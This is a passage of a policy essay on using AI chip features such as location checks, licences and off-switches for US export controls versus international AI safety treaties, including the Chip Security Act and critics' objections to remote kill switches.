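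A treaty could divide the signing power, as in the FlexHEG design. If five governments held keys and four had to sign, nearly 190 others would still have none. If every government had a key and a simple majority could change the rules, countries without data centres could shut down those of other countries. It is hard to imagine the United States or China agreeing to that. A compromise might give a few votes to regional groups such as the African Union. Most individual governments would still have very little control, but more than under a licence from Washington.

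Some safety proposals are openly modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. Ansari describes a plan by Haydn Belfield, an AI governance researcher, for a Secure Chips Agreement based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states and obliges the other members not to acquire such weapons, in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise to pursue disarmament. Most governments accepted this inequality because the alternative seemed worse. They might accept a similar bargain on AI if they thought the danger was comparable, but AI chips have far more everyday uses than enriched uranium, so they would lose more by being excluded.

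Writers outside the two leading countries describe the problem as dependence. *The Compute Hierarchy*, an essay from the Abu Dhabi research centre TRENDS, notes that discussions of inequality in AI usually concern access to the technology, bias in its decisions or weak regulation, and adds compute as a source of power. It draws on the economist Susan Strange's idea of structural power, the ability to shape the framework within which others have to act, and on weaponised interdependence, in which a state uses its control of a network's hubs to watch or exclude others. It describes middle powers' path to independence as narrowing. *Programmable Sovereignty*, published by the Portulans Institute, suggests that such countries pool enough compute to make their rules credible, because otherwise whoever controls the hardware can ignore those rules. Pooling would not help much, however, if every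 chip in the pool needed a foreign licence.

### The complaint of AI protectionism

Countries that import chips can accuse rich exporters of AI protectionism, meaning that the exporters invoke safety or security to keep the benefits of AI for their own industries. The complaint has some force in Southeast Asia. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that when the Trump administration moved to repeal the diffusion rule, it also seemed ready to impose controls on Malaysia and Thailand because smugglers were operating there. Washington had extended controls to Central Asia and the Middle East in 2023 partly for the same reason. By Carnegie's account, the smugglers had moved after the previous round of controls. An honest company in Kuala Lumpur could therefore lose access to chips because of what smugglers do.

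Protectionism normally keeps foreign goods out to help domestic producers, whereas chip controls stop domestic producers from selling abroad. Nvidia has lobbied against the controls. Any commercial gain would go to American companies that use chips, such as AI developers and cloud providers, which face fewer foreign competitors and fewer rival bidders for scarce processors. On this point, Cruz's suspicion of AI companies is more plausible than a general accusation against the American technology industry.

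States that import AI chips also protect their own industries. Tech Policy Press describes an EU measure, the Cloud and AI Development Act, that aims to keep non-European companies from running cloud infrastructure for sensitive work. European cloud companies would benefit whether or not security was the real purpose. Importing states are suspicious of American policy because it likewise combines a public justification with private gain.

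### Whether the controls have damaged cooperation

For a safety advocate, Triolo's most serious charge is that American policy has blocked an international safety regime. He quotes Amodei's 2017 warning that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", and observes that Amodei now wants to win that race. Triolo also fears that China might act against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence.

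Triolo's own chronology suggests that "blocked" is too strong. The chip controls began in October 2022. Britain started the Bletchley Park process, a series of international meetings on AI safety, in 2023, and Triolo says it made much progress over the next 18 months. Toner points to other causes of the poor relations. China suspended talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. When the two governments did meet in Geneva to discuss AI in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who knew almost nothing about AI. Toner has an interest in defending a policy that CSET helped to shape, but she accepts that the chip controls had "certainly some marginal effect" on relations. The controls probably made cooperation harder without being the main reason it failed.

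Triolo also argues that the companies building China's best models have little or no connection with its military. CSET's study of almost 3,000 Chinese military contracts, which Toner describes, found universities and smaller, newer companies among the suppliers. This makes a clean separation between civilian and military AI less likely, though it doesn't link any leading AI developer to the military.

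As alternatives to the controls, Triolo proposes direct talks between Washington and Beijing, looser controls on chips for running models, and Chinese membership of industry safety groups. A supporter of a safety treaty could accept all of these. He also wants the whole industry to publish its model weights, which would make developers more transparent, but nobody could withdraw a dangerous model once its weights were public.

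### How safety could make dominance respectable

Phenomenal World asks whose priorities count as the "national interest". It describes an alliance between security officials who want to keep technology from China and Silicon Valley executives who want to sell it. For several years the two groups could agree on export controls, but in 2025 the executives wanted new markets, and Nvidia's chief persuaded President Trump to let the company sell its H20 chip to China. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Officials now justified selling chips by the need to beat China, the same reason they had given for refusing to sell them.

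Both policies aim at dominance, one by excluding other countries and the other by making them dependent. The essay argues that dependence will also hurt poorer countries. China grew rich partly by learning from foreign technology, but AI companies rent out access to a finished service, and a country that builds that service into its infrastructure will find it expensive to leave. Phenomenal World expects the same from China, which has launched a World AI Cooperation Organization and has been building data centres in Latin America for years.

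Safety arguments could be just as flexible, since they can justify denying chips to China, keeping a long American lead and monitoring data centres on other continents. They can also win over people who would reject an appeal to national power. An engineer who would never help Washington cut off a rival might gladly design a location check for a future treaty, though export officials would probably be the first to use it. This charge is stronger than an accusation of pretext because it doesn't require anyone to be lying.

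The charge's weakness is that American officials have rarely needed safety arguments to justify export controls. The reasons in the 2022 rule were military and humanitarian, and Triolo himself observes that the second Trump administration put less emphasis on safety while expanding the controls. Safety arguments may have more influence on scientists and allied governments, but neither Triolo nor Phenomenal World identifies a decision that those arguments changed.

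Phenomenal World also calls the industry's hopes of superintelligence "likely vaporware". Readers who agree will naturally see talk of catastrophic risk as ideology, because it would have no other purpose, but those who think the danger is real can believe that a policy both serves American power and reduces the danger. AI has advanced enough since October 2025 to make the vaporware view harder to defend.

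The best reply to the legitimation charge is that many safety proposals would restrict their authors' own countries. Ansari lists several, including the "Global Compute Pause Button" and a conditional safety treaty with mutual verification. The cap of 10^24 operations in the 2025 draft treaty would restrict American companies most, because they train most of the largest models. People who wanted only an excuse for American dominance would not propose this. Belfield's plan is harder to classify because it combines domestic regulation and an international agency with a US-led partnership to build frontier AI, which would constrain American developers but also help them stay ahead.

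### Telling legitimation from a sincere overlap of aims

As long as a policy serves both safety and American power, its supporters will behave in much the same way whether they care about one or the other. Their behaviour is better evidence of their motives when the two aims conflict.

| Situation | If safety mainly serves to justify dominance | If people sincerely hold both aims |
|---|---|---|
| China offers a verifiable training cap that also binds American companies | Supporters keep finding reasons to refuse | They accept, or give up some advantage to get it |
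| Good evidence shows that a control makes accidents more likely | They keep the control and change the argument | They ask the government to relax it |
| A safety rule would slow American developers and not Chinese ones | Their support disappears | They still support it if the benefit is worth the lost lead |
| Importing countries ask for a share of the signing keys | They refuse without naming a risk | They agree, or explain what danger sharing would create |

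Amodei passes one of these tests, since he has called for mandatory outside testing that would apply to his own company. He has also consistently opposed selling advanced chips to China, so his record fits a sincere belief in both aims better than a pretext. The official reasons for the controls are more ambiguous. Toner recalls that they shifted from military uses and human rights to advanced AI in general, and then, under Trump, to market share in chips. She found "very little clarity" about the goal. The controls stayed in place and expanded during the first shift, as one would expect if the reasons were mostly for show. During the second shift, however, the policy also changed, and the government began to allow more sales.

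These tests apply to people, but a government can use sincere people's arguments for its own ends. To show that this happened, a critic would need memos, minutes or testimony showing that officials or allied governments rejected the strategic case for a control and then accepted the control on safety grounds. The documents the Washington Examiner obtained concern how Buchanan got his job and who paid him, so they don't show whether this happened. A Chinese offer of a verifiable cap would be a better test of American supporters than any archival document, but neither government has publicly proposed a cap that would bind them both.

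## The objection to any remote control over chips

Safety advocates and export officials want to restrain different people, but both want somebody to be able to monitor or stop a chip after its sale. Some critics reject that power whatever its purpose, because they think its original purpose gives chip owners no lasting protection. A chip can check the signature on a licence, but not the signer's reasons for granting or refusing one. If control of the signing key passed from a treaty body to a government in a trade dispute, that government would decide whether the chips ran.

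### A switch in someone else's hands

Two months after RAND and CNAS published their designs, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, urged Washington to reject them in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*. He gave the example of an Indian company that buys 10,000 processors and resells them to a Chinese firm. Under RAND's offline licensing, Nvidia or the US government could refuse further licences and make the chips useless. But the same refusal would just as easily disable chips that had never left India, and Castro expected users in the United States and abroad to fear that Washington could shut down their computers.

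Americans have the same fear when they are the buyers. Castro pointed out that the Biden administration was then worried that China might remotely disable connected cars on American roads and cranes in American ports. The comparison is persuasive because officials were worried about what China could do with the cranes, regardless of what the manufacturers had intended. Castro also thought the features would raise the price of American chips without adding anything customers wanted. He objected less to RAND's fixed sets, which he called a much narrower measure. If a manufacturer permanently limits a chip's connections at the factory, there is no key that someone else could later obtain.

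Nvidia objects on security grounds in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published on 5 August 2025. Five days earlier, Chinese regulators had questioned the company about possible backdoors in the H20, as Sun reported in *Nvidia Denies Chinese Allegations of ‘Kill Switches’ in AI Chips* (2025). Nvidia called built-in switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because anyone who broke into one could use it. Its main precedent is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip introduced by the US National Security Agency in 1993 that gave the government access to its keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and users did not trust a product that the government could get into. Nvidia also compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

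The security argument applies better to some designs than to others. Nvidia objected to secret backdoors and single points of failure, but FlexHEG's design would be public and Petrie's off-switch would consist of thousands of separate circuits. Those circuits would still depend on whoever issued the licences. A thief with the signing key could keep smuggled chips running, and a hacker who took the licensing office offline could eventually stop every chip that needed its licences. Nvidia listed medical scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles among the products that use its processors, but the main American proposals concern data-centre chips. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to reassure foreign customers.

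### Limits on companies and universities

Jai Vipra, in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, is more concerned with what governments and chip companies would do to ordinary users. Vipra, then a fellow at a law school in Rio de Janeiro, published the article in 2024 in *St Antony's International Review*, an Oxford journal. Vipra warns of function creep, in which a technology comes to be used beyond its original purpose. For example, police may adopt facial recognition to find missing children and soon use it for mass surveillance. Vipra expected governments with chip controls to be able to stop any computing they found inconvenient, including a company's normal business if the state favoured its competitor.

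A licence that expires also limits a buyer's ownership of the chip. Vipra compared chip controls to the digital locks on films and e-books, which let sellers restrict or delete things people have already paid for. If a chip designer or the US government could decide how customers used their chips, companies and universities would face what Vipra called "entirely arbitrary restrictions" on the models they could train. Vipra thought this would be especially harmful in AI, where a few large companies already dominate and new competitors need chips to challenge them.

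Vipra also argued that the controls might fail at their original purpose and still leave governments and companies with more power. A well-funded smuggler might break the controls on stolen chips, while a university that bought its chips honestly would remain subject to them. No government has yet required such licences, so this is a prediction. But even people who share the original goal have a reason to ask what else the controls could be used for.

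### How a feature can change its purpose

Nvidia has made its own monitoring software mandatory for some customers. In its 2025 statement, the company approved of monitoring tools that customers use with their "knowledge and consent", and contrasted optional features with hardware backdoors. It introduced Fleet Intelligence that year as a tool for customers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence. Yildirim (2026), in *Nvidia Tightens Security Ahead of Jensen Huang's Hearings*, reported that the software would help neoclouds show compliance in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security.

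According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Nvidia told customers that the new requirement would help combat smuggling. That may be a good reason, and the software doesn't disable anything. But a tool for managing one's own machines became part of export enforcement without a new chip or an act of Congress. The Commerce Department has just issued rules to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips remotely through data centres abroad, and Nvidia says it will apply them worldwide. To enforce these rules, officials will want to know who is using a chip as well as where it is, and the tool could be extended to collect that information.

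Three further steps could turn a feature that only reports into one that disables chips. Suppose that in 2027 a data centre in Malaysia buys chips with firmware that answers location checks.

1. **A firmware update.** The manufacturer, at Washington's request, writes a new version that slows a chip unless a landmark server has confirmed its location in the past week. This is region locking, which Petrie and colleagues also describe, and CNAS (2024) would have delivered early operating licences the same way.
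2. **A new licensing condition.** The Commerce Department allows further sales only to customers who have installed the update. The data centre could refuse and keep its old chips running, but it would get no new ones.
3. **A change of government.** A new administration quarrels with Malaysia and adds it to the list of forbidden destinations. The chips haven't moved, but a week later they all slow down.

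Officials could defend the first two steps as measures against smuggling, and the third requires only changing a list. Export policy can change much faster than data centres replace their chips. The AI diffusion rule, for example, was four months old when a new administration moved to repeal it.

### Power over the world's compute

Some people who take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously also oppose strict worldwide controls, because they fear the government that would run them. As more of the economy comes to depend on AI, whoever can switch off the chips gains power over everyone who uses them. A ruler who captured the system could keep AI for the police and the army, deny it to opponents, and perhaps never lose power. These critics think a permanent dictatorship could be as bad as the disasters the controls are supposed to prevent. They also think governments shouldn't build such a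 system while democracy is weakening in many countries.

They also reject the comparison between AI chips and uranium. Inspectors can watch a country's enrichment plants and reactors without monitoring the households that use the electricity. AI chips do the useful work, so a regulator who wants to stop only the dangerous work has to learn something about everyone's work. FlexHEG's designers hope to do this without revealing private data, but nobody has shown that this would work at scale. How intrusive the control is also depends on the rule. A cap of 10^26 operations would affect a handful of companies, whereas the monitoring in the 2025 draft treaty would reach university laboratories.

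Supporters of compute governance concede much of this. An article in Lawfare that explains the advantages of governing AI through chips also warns that doing so could violate civil liberties and "entrench authoritarian regimes". O'Gara and colleagues accept that centralising power could increase government misuse, but they doubt that the features would add much to governments' existing digital surveillance. A supporter can also reply that a company or state that built far more powerful AI than anyone else would hold dangerous power too, with no treaty to restrain it. Nobody can measure either risk well. The critics' argument is strongest against a permanent global licensing system, and much weaker against a check that shows roughly which country a chip is in.

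### Shared keys and open designs

One remedy is to divide the keys among several parties, as FlexHEG would do for changes to its rules. Petrie notes that off-switches could also require several parties to agree. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so an owner's chips would stop only if all of them refused. The table shows how the result changes with five governments as the number of required signatures rises.

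| Signatures needed for a licence | Refusals needed to stop a chip | Governments needed to exempt a chip from a cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

Requiring signatures from more governments makes it harder to exempt a favoured developer, but also makes it easier to shut down an innocent one. Five governments would therefore face the same dilemma as two rivals.

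Shared approval answers Castro's fear of a unilateral American shutdown, provided that one signature, or a few, is enough to keep the chips running. It would also prevent an election in one country from changing the system's purpose. But owners would have to trust the five governments not to act together, and governments without keys would gain no say. If one company could replace the firmware that counts the signatures, it could bypass them, so the same five governments would have to approve firmware updates too.

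Vipra argued that if the United States imposed the controls alone, other countries couldn't verify that it had no secret backdoors or that it wasn't making unmonitored chips for itself. A public design like FlexHEG's would help their engineers look for backdoors, but those countries would still need factory inspections to detect unmonitored chips. Even with a fully open design, owners could see what a keyholder is able to do, but a kill switch would be no harder to use.

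### Features that only report

Aarne and Petrie argue that a system that only verifies an agreement gives governments no new power to restrict anyone directly. This answers much of the objection, because a hostile government that took control of a location check could learn where chips were but couldn't use the check to turn them off. The government could still use that information to decide whom to punish, for example by refusing to sell a company more chips.

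A promise that a chip will report and do nothing else is only as reliable as the chip's firmware. Firmware already controls clock speed, so an update could slow the chip without any special off-switch. Manufacturers have this power today, so owners would still have to trust Nvidia even if they rejected every governance feature. Owners would be safer if nobody could force them to install an update, as in the verification-only version of FlexHEG, but they might then keep running firmware with known flaws.

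Reports can also leak. O'Gara and colleagues point out that AI hardware is already a major target for spies, and that monitoring features could give them a new way in. If a leak revealed one developer's breakthrough to its competitors, it could speed up the dangerous race that the feature was meant to slow. A location check reveals very little about a developer's work, but a system that inspects training runs would handle some of the industry's most valuable secrets.

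### What the law would forbid

Aarne and Petrie propose that states limit the controls to genuine threats to international security, keep them off personal devices, and write these protections into national laws or even constitutions. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) shows how hard such limits are to draft. The original bill had no clause about kill switches. Under it, the Commerce Secretary would have to study ways of verifying workloads and of changing how illegally acquired chips function, and could then require additional features for any national security or foreign policy objective he or she considered appropriate.

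Later versions are narrower. In July 2025 the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) added a clause on kill switches and geofencing (region locking). The clause also appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the version offered for the defence bill in June. The instructions to study workload verification and changes to smuggled chips are gone, as is the reference to any foreign policy objective.

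FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the Act, told lawmakers in March that the bill ensured the required features would not affect how chips function. The June text gives a weaker assurance. Nothing in it may be construed to "direct" the Secretary to require a kill switch, but that clause doesn't forbid the Secretary from requiring one. A court might take the clause as evidence that Congress didn't want kill switches, but a Secretary who wanted one could argue otherwise. The text also leaves the Secretary's other enforcement powers intact, and lets the Secretary require "enhanced" mechanisms later and add any country to the destinations of concern. The final wording could still differ. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, congressional leaders have agreed to put the Act in the defence bill but had not released the text by 4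 December.

A real prohibition from Congress would help because the government would have to change the law in public before it changed the chips. The protection would still depend on American legislators and judges. A company in Kuala Lumpur has no say in choosing them, and Congress could repeal the prohibition in an emergency.

Some safety advocates want the purpose to change. The Act would let the Commerce Department keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, wants this record to be compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify a treaty. Rehman supports a pause in AI development and would welcome the kind of reuse that Vipra fears. Once the record existed, a government could also use it for purposes that neither would support.

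The Act also counts on-site audits as a chip security mechanism, and these avoid remote control altogether. An auditor who checks chips at a data centre leaves behind nothing that a later government could reprogram. Audits meet the objection more fully than shared keys or legal promises, but they need far more staff, and an owner can refuse entry. Rehman adds that the Act specifies only "periodic" audits, but they have to be unannounced because a company that knew the date could move the evidence.

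## How the purpose changes the features that get built

Auditing the number of chips is much the same work for an export agency as for a treaty body. But an engineer building a check into the chip must decide, among other things, what it measures and whose signature it accepts, and the right choices depend on the check's purpose.

| Design choice | Enforcing export controls on China | Verifying a limit that binds both the United States and China |
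|---|---|---|
| What the chip reports | Roughly where it is | Where it is, what work it does and which chips it works with |
| Which chips carry the feature | American chips sold abroad | Advanced AI chips in both countries, including Chinese-made ones |
| Who holds the keys | The manufacturer, under American law | Both governments, or a larger group |
| Whether the rival can inspect the design | Unnecessary | Essential |
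| Whether the chip reports or stops | Either | Either |
| Who might tamper with it | Smugglers and their customers, whose chips an inspector may never see again | A government with its own chip laboratories, whose chips inspectors can revisit |

The biggest difference is in what the chip reports. According to CSIS, critics of location checks point out that a chip in Singapore would report the same location whether it served an American university or a Chinese military contractor. That limitation may be acceptable to an official looking for smuggled chips, but not to a treaty inspector. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief on how outsiders could check developers' claims, lists location alongside the use of compute for training or running models, the origin of training data and compliance with safety tests. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) proposes sending a program's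 instructions through an interlock beside the AI chip, where a secure processor could calculate the maximum number of operations before the program ran.

A treaty would still need location checks, because inspectors have to find a chip before they can check its work. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research on verifying agreements makes tracking chips the first goal and suggests building or retrofitting them to confirm their location. O'Gara and colleagues add that location reports could help governments work together to keep advanced chips from terrorists. Location verification therefore belongs in both specifications, and the disagreement is about what else to include.

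Export officials can ignore chips made in China, because export controls are meant to stop China from getting better ones. A treaty to pause AI training would have to cover the weaker chips too, because a developer can make up for their lower performance by using more of them. In March 2026, FDD Action (2026) quoted Chris McGuire, a former US official, as saying that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. If that ratio is right, 500,000 of Huawei's best chips could do roughly the work of 100,000 of the best American ones, so a pause that covered only American chips would leave China free to train on its own.

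The need to cover both countries also affects the keys and how open the design is. An American manufacturer can keep its security design secret and sign every firmware update itself, and that may satisfy the Commerce Department. But Chinese officials would then have little reason to believe reports from chips in Texas, since the manufacturer could alter the firmware or leave some chips off the register. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest building the guarantee processor from open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, and encouraging Nvidia to publish the design of its own security processor.

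Whether a chip is designed to report or to stop working doesn't show which of the two purposes it serves. Some supporters of export controls want smuggled chips to stop working, while the FlexHEG designers lean towards having chips used under a treaty only report.

### Ansari's ratings

Ansari's April 2026 survey is the most systematic attempt to match mechanisms to uses. Ansari collected twenty mechanisms from the published literature, of which seven monitor computing, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. Some of the twenty, such as cloud companies' records and export controls, are not chip features. Ansari described how each mechanism works and how someone might defeat it, and rated its readiness as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Some received two ratings because one version was closer to use than another.

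Ansari then rated each mechanism in four situations as a strong fit, usable with caveats or of little use. The table lists the mechanisms central to Ansari's discussion of each situation.

| Use | Most suitable mechanisms | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Cloud companies' records, customer identity checks, classification of workloads, workload attestation, training licences | Mostly deployable or near-term |
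| Agreement between two states | Location tracking, remote attestation, remote disablement, export controls, controls on chip-making equipment | Mixed |
| Treaty among many states | Compute metering, proof of training, FlexHEG, off-switches, physical inspection, controls on chip-making equipment | Chip features need research and development; inspection is deployable |
| Voluntary use by companies | Cloud companies' records, workload attestation, control of cloud access, internal licences | Mixed, but little that requires new hardware |

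Proof of training requires a developer to save the model's weights at intervals and log the data used between saves, so that an inspector can repeat parts of the run and compare the results. Like compute metering, it would be valuable under a treaty but still needs research. Ansari concluded that treaties most need the least mature mechanisms, while domestic regulators can start with existing ones.

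That conclusion has important exceptions. Ansari also rated location tracking highly for treaties, and the software version of it is near-term. Inspectors can already visit data centres, and power monitoring, which also suits a treaty, is deployable too. The gap in readiness is mainly in features that would show what a chip computes without exposing the owner's secrets. Governments can count and locate chips much sooner.

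Ansari did not consult a panel of experts, and the ratings rest on published work, so chip companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. The category for two states also combines mutual agreements with one-sided controls, because Ansari treats American export controls as a one-sided version of a bilateral agreement. Ansari rates remote disablement highly partly because it gives the seller leverage after the sale, but a government that can switch off its rival's chips doesn't need the rival's agreement. A high rating in that category may therefore reflect a feature's value for coercion as much as for mutual restraint.

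Ansari's analysis of attackers helps more to separate the purposes. A company trying to avoid a fee would mostly look for software flaws. A well-funded criminal group could also measure a chip's power use to extract its keys, or disturb its voltage to make it accept an invalid licence. A government could edit the circuits with an ion beam, but this would be impractical for thousands of chips. Ansari worries more that a government would insert a backdoor during design or manufacturing, which would compromise every chip produced.

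Ansari concluded that treaty chips must show signs of a break-in when an inspector returns, as seals do in nuclear inspections, but don't have to be impossible to break into. Export enforcement can be harder in this respect, because a smuggled chip may never come back to an inspector and evidence of tampering would go unseen. If the Commerce Department wanted the chip to stop working in China, the chip would have to resist tampering by its owner indefinitely and on its own. A treaty that relied on chips to enforce its rules would need the same protection.

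### From boot control to location

The Chip Security Act shows how politics and deadlines can narrow a specification. On 5 May 2025, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported that Representative Bill Foster planned a bill to track chips after their sale and to prevent them from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls. Blocking unlicensed chips would be technically harder than tracking, but Foster, a former particle physicist who had designed chips, wanted to begin discussing both with manufacturers.

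Three days later Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. The original Senate text required location verification within 180 days but didn't require boot control. Its closest provision to boot control was a study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips, which was also to cover workload verification. If the Commerce Secretary had found either method appropriate, exported chips would have needed it within two years of the study's completion. Foster co-sponsored the House version on 15 May.

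The July 2025 draft removed both methods from the study, and U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) still omitted them in August. The August text also gave the Secretary a year instead of 180 days and stated that nothing in it required location features in hardware. It accepted regular audits, or an American company's certification that it still controlled all its chips, as alternatives to timed signals. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill 42–0 in March 2026. A letter published by American Compass, a conservative think tank, described the bill simply as a way to fight smuggling through location verification.

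The deleted items were the most relevant to a pause. Workload verification could show whether a developer was observing it, and a start-up licence could help enforce it. But the original bill called for only a study of these features, and the Secretary might have rejected both.

CSIS wrote that supporters stressed the bill's narrow scope as concern grew in the chip industry. Some of those supporters care a great deal about AI safety. Nvidia has demanded that chips have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the Fund doesn't want them either. It also says that the Act forbids them, which overstates the clause it quotes. This may be good politics, since a bill that alarmed chip buyers might not pass. But it also means that the advocacy arm of a safety organisation is defending the Act by promising that it leaves out a feature that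 an enforced pause would need.

The deadline narrows the choice further, because a manufacturer with one year to comply will update the firmware rather than redesign the chip. According to CSIS, major design changes take two to three years, and designing a leading AI chip costs upwards of $500 million. Since its first draft, the Act has also required only location techniques that are already "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law. This spares manufacturers from having to invent something in a few months, but it also means the main requirement can't push them to develop a compute meter.

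### One chip with two specifications

Suppose a company buys 10,000 H100-class chips for a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. To enforce export controls, the manufacturer registers each chip's identity, loads firmware that responds to landmark servers, and runs a location check every week. If a chip responds too slowly or not at all, the manufacturer reports it to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and somebody investigates.

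Suppose the United States and China agree to pause training runs above 10^25 operations, and Malaysia joins them. At the speed used in earlier examples, the data centre could complete a forbidden run in 29 days. The chips would pass four weekly location checks in that time because they never left Johor. If a smuggler instead took them to Shenzhen and the new owner used them only to run an existing chatbot, the location checks would raise an alarm even though the pause allowed that use.

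To verify the pause, the chips in Johor would also have to count their operations and record which other chips they exchanged data with. Both governments would need landmark servers, and the chips should accept new firmware only if both governments had signed it. China would want the same checks on chips in Texas, and the United States would want them on Huawei's chips in Shenzhen.

The specifications also differ in how much failure they can tolerate. If attackers defeated the controls on 1 per cent of a million chips and smugglers took all 10,000 to China, they would add less than half a per cent to the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates China already has. An export official could still call the policy a success. But if a government defeated the controls on 10,000 of its own chips during the pause, it could finish a forbidden training run in a month.

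### What could be converted later

Both versions of the Johor chip would build on three features that the H100 already has: an identity key from the factory, secure boot (which rejects firmware without a valid signature), and attestation. An export rule might lead manufacturers to test and strengthen these features.

The next table shows what else the pause would need if the chips had only those parts and a location check.

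| Needed for the pause | How governments could get it |
|---|---|
| Location checks that both sides trust | Add landmark servers and update the firmware |
| A shared register of chips | Open the exporters' records and add chips that were never exported |
| Records of connections between chips | Replace the servers' network cards |
| Evidence of physical tampering | Add seals, sensors and cameras |
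| A counter the owner can't falsify | Build new chips |
| Firmware that no single company can replace | Probably build new chips |
| Off-switch circuits spread across the chip | Build new chips |
| Confidence that the factory added no backdoor | Build new chips under joint inspection |

The counter needs new chips because firmware can access the counters on existing ones. Shared control of firmware is difficult because the factory determines whose signature the chip will accept. The manufacturer could issue an update that required two governments' approval, but it could also sign another update that removed the requirement. Encryption methods built into the hardware can also be permanent, and Ansari notes that owners may have to replace the hardware if a method becomes unsafe.

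Off-switches have to be part of the original design, so a designer would have to settle their size before the chip went into production. That size is still in doubt. Ansari thinks Petrie's allowance of 40,000 transistors for each security block is tight, because circuits that hide power use and detect voltage attacks take up more space.

Petrie and colleagues describe how a conversion might work. The first version would combine the chips' existing security features with a custom network card, which would act as the guarantee processor for a server or a small group of servers. Locks, seals and cameras would protect the equipment. If governments later wanted an agreement, American engineers would share the design documents and source code with experts from the other side, who would take apart a sample of the devices to check that they matched.

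Petrie and colleagues admit that this system would not be fully trustworthy, because nobody from the other side would have watched the factories. They propose converting the early equipment as a stopgap, then replacing it after an international body has approved a new design and monitored its production. The stopgap could still be very valuable in a crisis, when the alternative might be to wait years for better chips.

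### A step towards safety or a diversion

People who see export-control features as a step towards safety expect them to bring research funding and practical experience. CNAS (2024) proposed that chip companies pay for the research in return for a promise that hardware with the right features would face no new restrictions. Petrie and colleagues hoped that early use in data centres would reveal the features' flaws long before a treaty depended on them.

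This works only if the export rules require more than companies can already do. Petrie and colleagues were counting partly on the AI diffusion rule, which would have required strict protection of advanced models in many foreign data centres. They saw opportunities in it for location checks, encryption and chips that wipe their memory if someone tampers with them. They published in April 2025, and the Trump administration moved to repeal the rule the following month. The Chip Security Act is a much weaker replacement for this purpose, because a company can satisfy it with firmware or audits.

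Cost gives little reason for the opposite worry, that export features divert effort from safety features. The firmware for location checks would cost under $1 million, compared with $500 million or more to design a leading chip, so cancelling the checks would barely help pay for a compute meter.

Lost time is a more serious concern. Ansari relies on CNAS's estimates that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If manufacturers began work on a meter now, it would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Under the August 2025 draft, the study of further features would be due two years after the Act became law. If Congress passed the Act this month and manufacturers waited for the study, the meter would come into wide use between mid-2034 and the end of 2036. Ansari expects governments to lose the power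 to impose such features between 2032 and 2036, as more countries learn to make advanced chips. Those dates are rough, but a two-year wait could plausibly use up the remaining time. Even after that wait, the study would no longer have to consider workloads.

A treaty might not have to wait for any of this. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, found that, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, states could probably verify many agreements without speculative advances. Some would need only existing hardware. Scher and Thiergart pointed out that inspections could start as soon as governments allowed them.

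The least technical parts of the Chip Security Act would therefore be the easiest to adapt for a safety agreement. An official who has spent three years checking serial numbers in Johor for signs of smuggling could do much the same job for a treaty body, and a register of exported chips would be a useful start on a register of all chips. The location check would transfer too, once both sides had landmark servers. These would be modest steps towards a safety agreement, because they would help inspectors find chips but do very little to show what the chips were computing.

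A company can comply with the Act without protected counters or shared control of firmware, so something other than the Act will have to get those features built. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government body that funds ambitious research, commissioned the FlexHEG account from Petrie and his colleagues. Similar funders will probably have to pay for the features' development before any treaty requires them if manufacturers are to have them ready for a coming generation of chips.

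## Whether domestic developers would be bound, or only exported chips

In the Johor example, China would want chips in Texas to carry the same checks as chips in Malaysia. The Chip Security Act would not require this, because in every version from May 2025 to June 2026, its requirements begin when a company sends a chip abroad. An American developer could train a model of any size in Texas on chips with no security mechanism without violating the Act.

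### What triggers the requirements

The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, applies when a company exports, re-exports or transfers a covered chip "to or within a foreign country". A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another. A transfer within a country is a change of user or use there, such as when a Malaysian reseller hands servers to a Malaysian data centre. Each of these chips would need a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted it to a destination of concern, such as a country under an American arms embargo.

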